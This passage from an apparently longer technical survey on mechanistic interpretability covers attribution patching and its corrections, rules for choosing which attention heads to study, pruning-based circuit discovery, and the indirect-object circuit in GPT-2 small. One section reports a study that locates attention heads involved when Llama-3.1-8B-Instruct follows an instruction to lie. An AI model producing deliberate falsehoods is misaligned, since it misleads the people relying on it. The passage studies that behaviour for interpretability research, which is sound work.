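score = [1 / (L − 1)] × Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

The sum runs over all L layers, but it is divided by L − 1 because the pass that blocks the component's own layer gives an estimate of zero for the component's direct effect.

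Suppose the neuron above is in layer 5 of a 12-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 8. Blocking layer 5 gives 0, blocking layer 8 gives 1.00, and blocking each of the other ten layers gives 0.01. The score is (0 + 1.00 + 0.10) / 11 = 0.10. The neuron no longer looks negligible, though the exact match with its true effect is a coincidence of these numbers.

Kramár and colleagues then ranked the components by score and ran exact patching on them, starting with the highest-scoring. They compared methods by the total number of forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. On Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative they tried, including patching components in random order and patching groups of them to see which groups mattered. The changes in AtP\* reduced the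 number of important components that attribution patching missed.

Most of the improvement for attention came from recalculating the softmax. GradDrop recovered a few neurons with large effects. In two of the three worst cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect effects.

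To check for components that AtP\* misses, the AtP\* paper patches random subsets of the nodes outside the top 1,024. For each node, it compares the average effect of the subsets that contain the node with the average effect of those that don't. A node with a large effect should produce a large difference, so the comparison puts an upper limit on the size of any missed effect, at a chosen confidence level. This method assumes that the effects of patching several nodes roughly add up, which fails when components can substitute for each other.

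"AtP\*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" recommends the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. Over many pairs, cancellation tends to average out because it depends on the particular prompt, so recalculating the softmax is enough for attention and plain attribution patching is enough for neurons. The paper tests how well the methods rank components, but not how close the estimated effect sizes are to the true ones.

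### Averaging the gradient along a path

The gradient at x = 6 misleads because it describes only one end of the curve. Integrated gradients replace it with an average over points between the two activations:

estimated effect = (a clean − a corrupted) · average of ∇M from a corrupted to a clean

In the attention example, averaging the slope at x = 5, 3, 1 and −1 gives an estimated drop of 0.89, close to the true 0.88. If only one component changes along the path, the estimate approaches that component's exact effect as the number of points grows.

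Moving one component at a time, however, takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang (2026) calculate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that computing gradients at ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a single task. Exact patching takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so moving heads one at a time has no practical advantage over it.

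*EAP-IG* is a version that uses less compute by changing all the components at once. In the form that *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes, it follows a path between the two prompts' embeddings and scores every connection between components from the same few passes. This helps when the gradient is flat at the clean prompt. But because all the components change together, each score also reflects interactions between them and no longer estimates the effect of patching one alone.

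#### Changing the backward pass

GIM and RelP need only one backward pass, but they change how that pass treats the model's nonlinear steps. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) designed GIM, described in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, for heads that attend to several positions with the same information. Lowering one attention score in such a head shifts attention to another of these positions, so the output barely changes and each score's gradient is close to zero. GIM flattens the softmax during the backward pass so that these scores keep a gradient, holds the normalisation divisor fixed, and halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

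RelP treats the divisor, the attention weights and part of each neuron's activation function as constants. *RelP* (2025) reports that, on the John and Mary task, the method's estimates are closer to exact patching than attribution patching's are, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used RelP to rank the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

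Edin and colleagues object that holding attention weights constant can discard crucial information. For example, a backward pass with fixed attention weights would assign no importance to the heads that reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the ordinary gradient but add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in a component's activation, the exact effect is

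exact effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second-order correction adds ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes.

H would be far too large to build for a whole model, but the correction needs only its product with δ. Differentiating ∇M · δ gives this product directly. In Zhang and Wang's timings, the corrected estimates took just under three times as long as attribution patching.

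They also use the second term to judge whether an estimate is trustworthy:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. A score near zero means curvature hardly changes the estimate, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

For the attention weight that starts at x = 6, the first term predicts a drop of 0.020 and the second adds 0.079. The reliability score is therefore about 4, a clear warning. But the corrected drop of 0.10 is still far from 0.88, because the remainder is large. For such cases Zhang and Wang divide the change into equal steps and apply the correction afresh at each one:

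| Method | Predicted drop in attention |
|---|---|
| Gradient at x = 6 | 0.02 |
| Second-order correction at x = 6 | 0.10 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 0.89 |
| Recalculating the softmax, as in AtP\* | 0.88 (exact) |

#### Screen, flag, fix

Zhang and Wang combine these tools in a three-stage workflow:

1. Screen every component with attribution patching.
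2. Flag those whose reliability score exceeds a threshold.
3. Fix the flagged estimates with the second-order correction.

They report that on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 captured 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the compute. The saving is less clear than this suggests, because calculating a component's reliability score already requires ½ δᵀHδ, the number that the single-step correction adds. Once a researcher has the score, that correction needs no further compute, so flagging components saves compute only if the fix needs more, such as several steps or an exact patch.

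The score also flags many estimates that aren't badly wrong. In Zhang and Wang's test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%, but only 36% of all flagged estimates were off by that much.

Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest exact effect on the John and Mary task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the workflow's correction moved it up to 12th.

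#### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Attribution patching was already fairly accurate for a typical attention head, with a median error of 4% to 7%, and the correction reduced the error by 72% to 90%.

Errors were larger for the heads that mattered most. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of exact effects:

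| Model | Task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M | John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

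The five-step correction reduced the error by 82% for Llama-3.1-8B on the John and Mary task, but by less than 10% on factual recall. The difference between tasks is larger than any trend with model size. In Pythia-410M, the single-step correction more than doubled the error, because the patches were too large for a second-order approximation.

Integrated gradients along a single head's path should approach the exact effect given enough points, but for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall their error was 40.6%, almost the same as for the five-step correction. Using more points might not reduce this error, since in Pythia-410M on the John and Mary task the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Something other than curvature may therefore make these estimates differ from the exact measurements.

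#### Did earlier fixes address the wrong source of error?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to a patch, and that AtP\* and GIM correct only for nonlinearity near the patched component. In three models, the curvature of the whole network differed from the curvature of a neuron's own activation function by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local curvature alone gave errors above 750%. They also compared the methods directly in Pythia-410M:

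| Method | Error for heads | Error for neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| AtP\* | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% |
| Second-order correction | 1.0% | 11.7% |

The argument is fairly convincing for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, which come after the softmax, so any curvature must arise later in the network. This also means the comparison does not test the main repair in AtP\*, which applies to queries and keys. Zhang and Wang also had to reimplement AtP\* from its description.

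For neurons, however, their own results suggest that most of the error comes from the activation function itself. The 35.2% error is for patches to a neuron's input, just before its activation function. When they patched the neuron's output in the same model, the median error of attribution patching was 4.3%, though the later layers are the same in both cases. Their test of local curvature is also weak evidence, because the formula they give for it, ½ f″(z)δ², leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects the score.

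Kramár and colleagues note that exact patching gives the same result before or after the activation function. They patched neuron outputs because the estimate is more accurate there. This avoids most of the error without a correction, and Zhang and Wang found that the second-order term improved the estimates by only 2% to 7% when neuron outputs were patched.

### Spending a limited number of exact patches

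Gradient methods need little compute because they rely on a local linear approximation. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) also includes slower methods that search for a circuit by removing connections or learning which components to keep. Another option is to combine attribution patching with a few exact measurements. AtP\* measures exactly the components with the largest estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses some of its exact measurements to correct the estimates for components it never measures.

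The Guided-AP method relies on many components' estimates being wrong in the same direction on a given prompt. It patches a small sample of components spread across the whole range of estimates, then adds the median error to the estimate for every component it hasn't patched. It uses the remaining patching runs to check the largest estimates exactly.

In Gemma-2-9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons, the limit was 256 exact measurements per layer. Guided-AP had 17% to 26% less error than a method that spent the same amount of time measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Using the median error of the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

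Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each head's typical error from earlier prompts. This reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% in one of them on the John and Mary task. They project that an analysis needs hundreds to thousands of prompts before this method saves more computation than the initial measurements use.

More accurate estimates do not necessarily produce a better shortlist. In the neuron experiments, Guided-AP and checking only the largest estimates both found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. The correction is therefore most useful for measuring effect sizes accurately across a whole layer, while someone choosing a few neurons to study can check only the largest estimates.

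## Deciding what to examine closely: broad scans against targeted analysis

A sweep over the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B produces 1,024 scores, one per head. Working out what a single head does can take much longer than the sweep, so researchers need a rule for choosing which heads to study closely.

### Selection rules

The simplest rule is to take a fixed number of components from the top of the ranking. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) took the top five heads in each of 18 combinations of model and task. Disabling them damaged mainly the intended task in 13 combinations. In two others, it damaged the intended task but also did broader damage, and in the remaining three the heads failed the test for selectivity. Five heads did not suit every case equally well, since sometimes one head dominated, while several results for Llama and Mistral had broad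 tails with no obvious cutoff.

A percentile cutoff works the same way, but the number of components it keeps grows with the size of the model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of Chinchilla, used the 99.5th percentile, which would keep about five of 1,024 heads. Both rules return a shortlist even if no component matters.

Zhang and Nanda selected heads using a threshold of two standard deviations, which avoids judging plots by eye. On the John and Mary task, with a matched prompt and the logit difference, the threshold selected both negative name movers and three of the four heads that steer the name movers. However, it selected only one of the three name movers and one of the four heads that detect the repeated name.

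One reason a threshold can miss components is that a very strong component raises the standard deviation. Suppose one of 144 heads has an effect of 0.6, five have effects of 0.08 and the rest have none. The cutoff is then 0.11, so the five weaker heads fail. Without the strongest head, the cutoff would fall to 0.03 and all five would pass. If the effects add up, the rules give:

| Rule | Heads selected | Share of the behaviour restored |
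|---|---|---|
| Top three | The strongest and two of the five others | 76% |
| Two standard deviations | The strongest only | 60% |
| Add heads until the effect levels off | All six | 100% |

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, automate the threshold rule and add a minimum. A head passes if

|effect| − |average effect| > K × standard deviation

and they try values of K from 1 to 2.5. At least one effect in the sweep must also exceed a fixed minimum, such as 0.01, or they select no heads at all. This prevents the rule from choosing the largest of many negligible effects.

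#### Adding heads until the effect levels off

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, used the third rule to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows an instruction to lie. In each layer, they found the direction that separates true statements from false ones. In the early layers, this direction was nearly the same whether the prompt asked for honesty or lies. From about layer 9, the directions for the two prompts rotated apart, and by the later layers they were almost opposite.

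To find the attention heads involved in lying, Yang and colleagues replaced each head's activation in an honest run with its average activation from lying runs. They used 20 prompts that told the model to lie, with up to 100 examples for each. Replacing most heads' activations had little or no effect on the answer, and the heads with the strongest effects were concentrated in layers 13 to 15.

They then ranked the heads and patched the top k together, for k from 1 to 30. They measured the change in the model's preference between "True" and "False", and also the share of the rotation that the patch reproduced:

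rotation change = rotation after patching the honest run / rotation in the lying run

A few top heads recovered most of the effect on the answer, and the rotation increased along with it. The same number of random heads had almost no effect on the answer or the rotation. Yang and colleagues conclude that the rotation and the lying share a cause, but not that the rotation causes the lying.

Someone using this rule still has to decide where the curve is flat enough. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest weighing performance against size, so recovering 80% of the behaviour with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. They also warn that a list with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover all of the behaviour.

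### A budget for 1,024 heads

Consider a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a prompt of 20 tokens. For one pair of prompts, leaving aside the two unpatched runs, a researcher could choose between these plans:

| Plan | Calculation | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every head at every position | 32 × 32 × 20 | 20,480 |
| Each layer's whole attention output at every position, then the heads in 4 layers at 3 positions | (32 × 20) + (4 × 32 × 3) | 640 + 384 = 1,024 |
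| Every head, at all positions together | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |

The second plan needs a twentieth as many runs as the first, but it examines individual heads at only 12 of the 640 combinations of layer and position. The third needs as many runs as the second and tests every head, but it doesn't show where in the prompt each one matters. Testing its top ten heads at every position would add 200 runs. Longer prompts favour the third plan, because its first stage stays at 1,024 runs while the second plan's first stage needs more runs with every added token.

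The groups in a coarse scan do not have to be layers. Kramár and colleagues also tested a method called Blocks, which assigns components to groups at random, patches each group as a whole, and then tests the members of the strongest groups one by one. If five important components are in five different groups of size B, finding them among 20,480 takes about

20,480 / B + 5B runs

Groups of 64 take 320 + 320 = 640 runs. Groups of 16 or 256 would each take 1,360, because smaller groups lengthen the first stage and larger groups lengthen the second. A hierarchical version eases this trade-off by putting small groups inside larger ones. Kramár and colleagues recommend Blocks for a single pair of prompts when gradient estimates are unsuitable.

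### Effects that cancel within a layer

Any scan that patches components in groups can miss those whose effects cancel. Suppose two heads in layer 10 have effects of +0.4 and −0.4, and the only other active head, in layer 20, has an effect of +0.1. If the effects are additive, patching all the attention heads in layer 10 has no effect, while patching those in layer 20 has an effect of +0.1. A researcher who examines only the layer with the largest effect will study the weakest of the three heads and miss the other two.

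GPT-2 small has heads with opposing effects in this way. On the John and Mary task, head 10.0 is a name mover and head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so patching the whole attention output of layer 10 combines a helpful contribution with a harmful one. Even if such contributions only partly cancel, the layer's total effect may be too small to put it on the shortlist.

Random groups make this failure less likely. With groups of 64, two given components share a group only about 0.3% of the time, whereas a layer scan always groups two heads in the same layer together. The combined effect of the other components in a random group can still cancel out a strong component. If a researcher already has gradient estimates for the individual heads, summing their absolute values would give layer 10 a score of 0.8.

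Effects can also cancel across prompts. A head that adds 0.4 on half the prompts and subtracts 0.4 on the others has an average effect of zero, so Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt pair's estimate before averaging. They also saw a few components that mattered only for one name or object. Such components look unimportant when their effects are averaged over many prompts.

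### Starting broad or starting from a hypothesis

Broad scans are useful mainly because they can find components nobody expected. In the lying experiment, the rotation began around layer 9, but the heads with the largest effects were several layers later. A researcher who chose a layer based on where the rotation began could have missed those heads. A broad scan also needs fewer assumptions about how the model does the task, although it can still find only what the chosen prompts and metric reveal.

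A hypothesis lets a researcher write sharper prompts. Suppose the question is whether a head carries the name "Mary" or only the information that the answer is the second name. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", both would lead to "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter such a sentence, two of which separate these possibilities:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What changes |
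|---|---|---|
| Mary and John ... Mary | John, the second name | The name but not its position |
| John and Mary ... Mary | John, the first name | The name and its position |

A head that carries only the position should have an effect only with the second corruption, while a head that carries the name should have an effect with both.

A hypothesis can also suggest a better metric than the model's output. Once researchers have found a name mover, they can use its attention to "Mary" as the score and search for the components that control it. The Chinchilla study did this for multiple-choice questions. After finding heads that attend from the final token to the letter of the right option, it used path patching to find what increased that attention. Path patching changes only the connection between two chosen components. Some of the heads it found attended to the end of the right option's text,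 which suggests how the model gets from an answer's content to its letter.

Testing fewer components also makes chance findings less likely. A Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to account for many tests, divides the acceptable rate of false positives by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%:

| Components tested | Required p-value | Distance from zero in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
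| 5 heads chosen in advance | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| All 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00005 | 4.1 |
| All 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000001 | 5.3 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, a head's effect that is three standard errors from zero would be significant if researchers tested five heads, but not if they tested 1,024. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians could develop better corrections for researchers who screen thousands of neurons.

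Researchers cannot always choose which components to test in advance, because they first need a reason to suspect one. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistics of this problem, quotes the objection "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" Researchers can instead use a broad scan to form a hypothesis and then test it on new prompts.

### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

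The review calls it double dipping when researchers use the same data to choose a question and to answer it. In a sweep, this makes the selected components look stronger than they are.

Suppose none of 1,024 heads affects a task on average, but each head's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 100 prompts, each head's measured average will have a standard error of 0.02, and the largest of the 1,024 averages will typically be about 0.065 by chance. Measuring that head again on the same prompts will still give 0.065, even though its expected effect on new prompts is zero.

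Selection bias is worse for groups of heads. The top 30 in this example would have an average effect of about 0.046. If their effects are additive, patching all 30 together on the same prompts would score about 1.4, where 1 is full recovery of the behaviour. Thirty random heads would score close to zero. Comparing the top heads with random heads can therefore rule out selection bias only if the researcher uses new prompts.

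Yang and colleagues describe only one set of prompts for both ranking the heads and patching the top ones together, so choosing heads on the same prompts may have inflated their curve. This selection effect is unlikely to explain most of the result, because they used up to 2,000 examples and the top heads were concentrated in three layers. If the ranking were due to chance, the top heads would have been spread over all 32.

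*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) did separate the two steps. It chose the top five of 144 heads on one set of prompts for a copying task and measured the damage from disabling them on another. The ranking of all the heads was almost the same on both sets, with a correlation of 0.974. The study also compared the five heads with random heads and with random heads from the same layers:

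| Heads disabled | Average damage on new copying prompts (nats) |
|---|---|
| Top five | 0.412 |
| Random heads | 0.029 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

None of 1,000 random draws matched the top five, so the selection was not due to chance. But the heads were not clearly specific to copying. The damage to copying exceeded the damage to an arithmetic task by only 0.139 nats, which is within the range for random heads (−0.130 to 0.163). The damage to arithmetic was about two-thirds as large as the damage to copying. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so they may do general processing that many tasks need.

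Testing on new prompts from the same templates can't show whether a result holds for other wordings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends testing on held-out distributions, meaning new kinds of prompt as well as new examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

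### Narrowing the search by pruning

Pruning removes parts a network can do without. Two recent methods use it to reduce the computation needed to find important components. One tests large and small components together, and the other discards attention heads before a detailed search.

#### Pruning at several granularities at once

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, avoid choosing layers first. They give every attention block, MLP block, head and neuron its own mask m, a number between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted activations:

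activation = m × clean + (1 − m) × corrupted

Training adjusts all the masks together. It rewards outputs that are close to the full model's and clearly favour the right answer, and it penalises every component that keeps its clean activation. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1. If the mask for a whole block is 0, the heads or neurons inside it are off too.

On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, this removed 76.4% of the heads and half of the MLPs, and the remaining circuit still chose the right name 95.8% of the time. On a task where the model must complete a date with a later year, only nine heads remained, with 99.2% accuracy. Haider and colleagues compared the time and memory their method needed with three others:

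| Method | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-granular pruning | 350 | 6.3 |
| Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients | 21 | 72.8 |
| Edge pruning, which learns a mask for each connection | 2,756 | 33.4 |
| DiscoGP, which learns masks for connections and weights | 2,926 | 17.6 |

The memory use reported for edge attribution patching is high because the whole dataset was loaded as one batch, so smaller batches should reduce it. The paper's own method also ran on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU.

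The smaller circuit matched the full model less closely. On the John and Mary task, its outputs had a KL divergence of 0.466 from the model's, compared with 0.169 for edge pruning. The method also doesn't show which of the remaining components exchange information.

More seriously, the pruned circuit may not be the one the model normally uses. Haider and colleagues' circuit for the John and Mary task contains no attention heads from layer 8, yet head 8.6, which helps steer the name movers, appeared in all six of Zhang and Nanda's sweeps. The two studies used different sentences, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the training also rewards a large gap between the right and wrong names, so it can favour a compact set of components that does the task over one that reproduces the model's usual computation. Haider and colleagues argue that this is less likely with corrupted activations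 than with zero ablation, because corrupted activations push the model towards the wrong answer.

#### Pruning before path patching

Andersen and colleagues use pruning only to choose which heads to test with path patching, which is slower. Ordinary path patching first tests which heads directly affect the output. It then treats each of those heads as a new target, tests the heads before it, and continues backwards through the model. Pruning a head in advance therefore saves one run for each target that comes after it in the model.

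Their method, accelerated path patching, starts with an existing pruning algorithm called FLAP, which scores heads by their weights and activations. Because FLAP often discards heads that a task needs, they added a version that uses the difference between the clean and corrupted activations:

score = |weight| × ‖clean activation − corrupted activation‖

A head that behaves the same way on both prompts scores close to zero. Some tasks also need such heads, so Andersen and colleagues keep every head that either version selects. They prune to the point just before performance drops sharply, then run path patching on the remaining heads.

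They tested four models on five tasks. Pruning removed 56% to 74% of the heads, and the whole procedure took 60% to 93% less computation than ordinary path patching. The losses varied widely. In the table, performance is the share of the logit difference that remains when all heads outside the circuit have corrupted activations:

| Model and task | Ordinary path patching | Accelerated path patching | Ordinary circuit's heads recovered |
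|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 21 heads, 97.0% | 19 heads, 82.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-2 large, John and Mary | 193 heads, 92.6% | 92 heads, 68.3% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, John and Mary | 62 heads, 76.3% | 36 heads, 76.3% | 56.5% |
| GPT-2 large, "he" or "she" after a name | 73 heads, 73.9% | 23 heads, 79.7% | 34.2% |

Andersen and colleagues report average performance of 76.0% for the ordinary method and 70.4% for the accelerated one, though their individual results for the ordinary method average 74.6%.

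For GPT-2 large on the John and Mary task, pruning kept only 53.4% of the heads in the ordinary circuit, which accounts for most of the missing heads. Path patching never tested the discarded heads, so it could not recover them. But the heads left after pruning still had a performance of 86.9%, so most of the drop to 68.3% came from the path patching that followed. On the pronoun task, the accelerated method recovered barely a third of the ordinary circuit's heads, yet the circuit it found was much smaller and performed better. The ordinary circuit also depends on a threshold and a particular set of prompts, so the share of its heads that another method recovers measures agreement between the methods, not how many of the truly important heads it found.

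## Examining a chosen layer: from an important head to a mechanism

Nanda swept the residual stream of GPT-2 small using the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ..." and a corrupted prompt that changed the second "John" to "Mary". In the early layers, patches restored the answer only at the changed name. During layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final "to" without passing through the tokens in between.

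At least two mechanisms would produce this plot. An earlier component might detect at the second "John" that the name is repeated, and heads in layers 7 and 8 might move that information to the final position. Or those heads might move only the name "John", and the model might compare it with the other names at the final position. Nanda points out that the sweep can't distinguish these mechanisms, because it shows where the information is but not what the model computes from it.

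A sweep over heads narrows the search. Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which Zhang and Nanda detected with the same corruption, are in the right layers to carry the information to the end, but their scores don't show what they read or write.

Before testing further, it helps to think about how a transformer could do the task. The TransformerLens tutorial notes that a head at the final "to" could not easily count names, since putting 0.3 of its attention on each of two "John" tokens has the same result as putting 0.6 on one. Checking for an earlier copy is easier at the second "John". The model could then copy both names to the end and have an MLP delete "John", or it could stop the copying heads from attending to "John". The first method is more likely if MLPs write most of the preference for "Mary" into the final residual stream, and the second is more likely if attention heads that attend to "Mary"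 write it.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, asking at each step which heads feed the ones they had already found. Ordinary activation patching can't answer this, because a patched head affects everything after it. Path patching limits the change to one connection, from a sender (a head) to a receiver (the final residual stream, or an input to a later head). Their procedure uses a normal prompt and a second prompt with three unrelated names:

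1. Run both prompts and save all the activations.
2. Run the normal prompt again with the sender's output taken from the three-name prompt. Freeze every other head at its original output, but let the MLPs respond.
3. Save the input that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the normal prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the saved one, and let everything after it respond.

The fall in logit difference in the last run measures how much the connection matters. Each sender takes two runs, so testing all 144 heads against one set of receivers takes 290 runs per pair of prompts, including the first two runs, which all the senders share. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over more than 200 pairs.

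Path patching can also distinguish structures that look identical in an ordinary sweep. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A and boosts or cancels its signal.

A "direct" connection between two heads may still run through the MLPs between them, because step 2 blocks routes through other heads but not through MLPs. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) also objects that path patching changes a whole set of routes that share a connection. Its alternative, IPE, changes a single complete route from the embeddings to the logits, and it recovered the known circuit on this task.

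### The heads that write the answer

When the final residual stream was the receiver, only a few heads had large effects. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference substantially, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. This suggests that attention heads, rather than an MLP, select "Mary".

The next step was to read the attention patterns, the weights each head places on each earlier token. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 placed an average of 0.59 of their attention from the final "to" on the correct name. This suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to, but a head can attend to a word and write something unrelated.

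Wang and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. They compared how much attention each head paid to a name with how strongly its output pointed towards that name's unembedding vector, and found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. They also tested copying without relying on the attention pattern:

1. Take the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name.
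3. Convert the result into token scores and check whether the name is in the top five.

The copy score is the share of names that pass. It was above 95% for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head, which is why Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Reversing the sign of their output gave a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

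### Queries, keys and values

The name movers can copy either name, so something must make them attend to "Mary". Another head can influence them through three inputs, and a researcher can patch each separately:

| Input | Where the model computes it | What a large effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The position that receives information, here the final "to" | Information at "to" controls where the head looks |
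| Key | The positions the head can attend to, such as "Mary" | Information at those positions controls how much attention they attract |
| Value | The same positions as the keys | Information at those positions is what the head moves |

For the name movers, Wang and colleagues tested only the queries. They reasoned that the values just copy the names, and that the key at "Mary" contains little about the task because "Mary" comes early in the sentence. The second reason is plausible, but they did not test it.

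Path patching into the queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, where the residual sweep had shown information moving to the final position: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads attend from "to" back to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. When Wang and colleagues patched all four connections at once, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named the four heads S-inhibition heads because these heads inhibit attention to the subject, "John".

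#### What the S-inhibition heads send

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John", or to avoid the position where "John" first appeared. In normal prompts the two instructions have the same result. Wang and colleagues separated them by taking the four heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserting them into runs on the original one. With "John and Mary ... John" as the original, the alterations work like this:

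| Sentence supplying the outputs | Position to avoid | Name to avoid | Logit difference, Mary − John |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary ... John | First name | John | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob ... Alice | First name | Unrelated | 2.45 |
| Mary and John ... Mary | First name | Mary | 1.77 |
| Mary and John ... John | Second name | John | −0.99 |
| Alice and Bob ... Bob | Second name | Unrelated | −1.96 |
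| John and Mary ... Mary | Second name | Mary | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone was enough to make the model prefer "John", while reversing the name alone was not. A simple sum fits all six results with an average error equal to 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 if the signal matches the original sentence and −1 if the signal is reversed. "Name" is coded the same way, but is 0 for an unrelated name.

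So layers 7 and 8 do carry the name "John", but the larger signal is a pointer to a location. The pointer seems to be relative, because adding text to the start of the source sentences while keeping the same distance between the two "John" tokens left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57, compared with 3.56). Wang and colleagues did not work out exactly how the model encodes the pointer.

### How the model detects the repeated name

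The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from the residual stream at the second "John". Patching their three inputs separately supported this. The values mattered most, the keys mattered somewhat, and the queries had no significant effect.

Using path patching into the values, Wang and colleagues found four heads that act at the second "John". Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which they called duplicate token heads, attend to the first "John". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "and", the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. An induction head continues repeated text by finding an earlier copy of the current token and attending to the token that followed it.

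An induction head needs information at "and" that the previous word was "John". This information should reach the head through its keys, so Wang and colleagues path-patched into the keys of induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 at "and". Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the main effects. Both attend mostly to the token just before their own position, which makes them previous token heads.

The three groups of heads behave similarly outside the task. Wang and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, which contain no names or grammar:

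- Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest scores of all 144 heads for attending to the previous token.
- Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token.
- Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy.

A final test linked these heads to the pointer. Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with the position reversed. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore supply the position, while the S-inhibition heads can presumably read the name directly from the second "John".

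A model can detect that a name is repeated before it learns to use that information correctly. *Detection Without Suppression* followed the task through training and found that accuracy drops below chance before recovering. During this dip, a probe at the second name in Pythia-160M classified whether it was a repeat with 99% accuracy, while the model answered correctly only 41% of the time. The probe result is weaker evidence than it looks, because probes already scored about 89% on an untrained model. Patching shows more clearly that the model was already responding to repetition during the dip, but in the wrong direction. Replacing the repeated name's activation with one from a name that was not a repeat improved the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip but lowered it by 4.13 after the recovery.

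### The 26 heads, and what the sweep missed

The complete circuit has seven classes of heads:

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Role |
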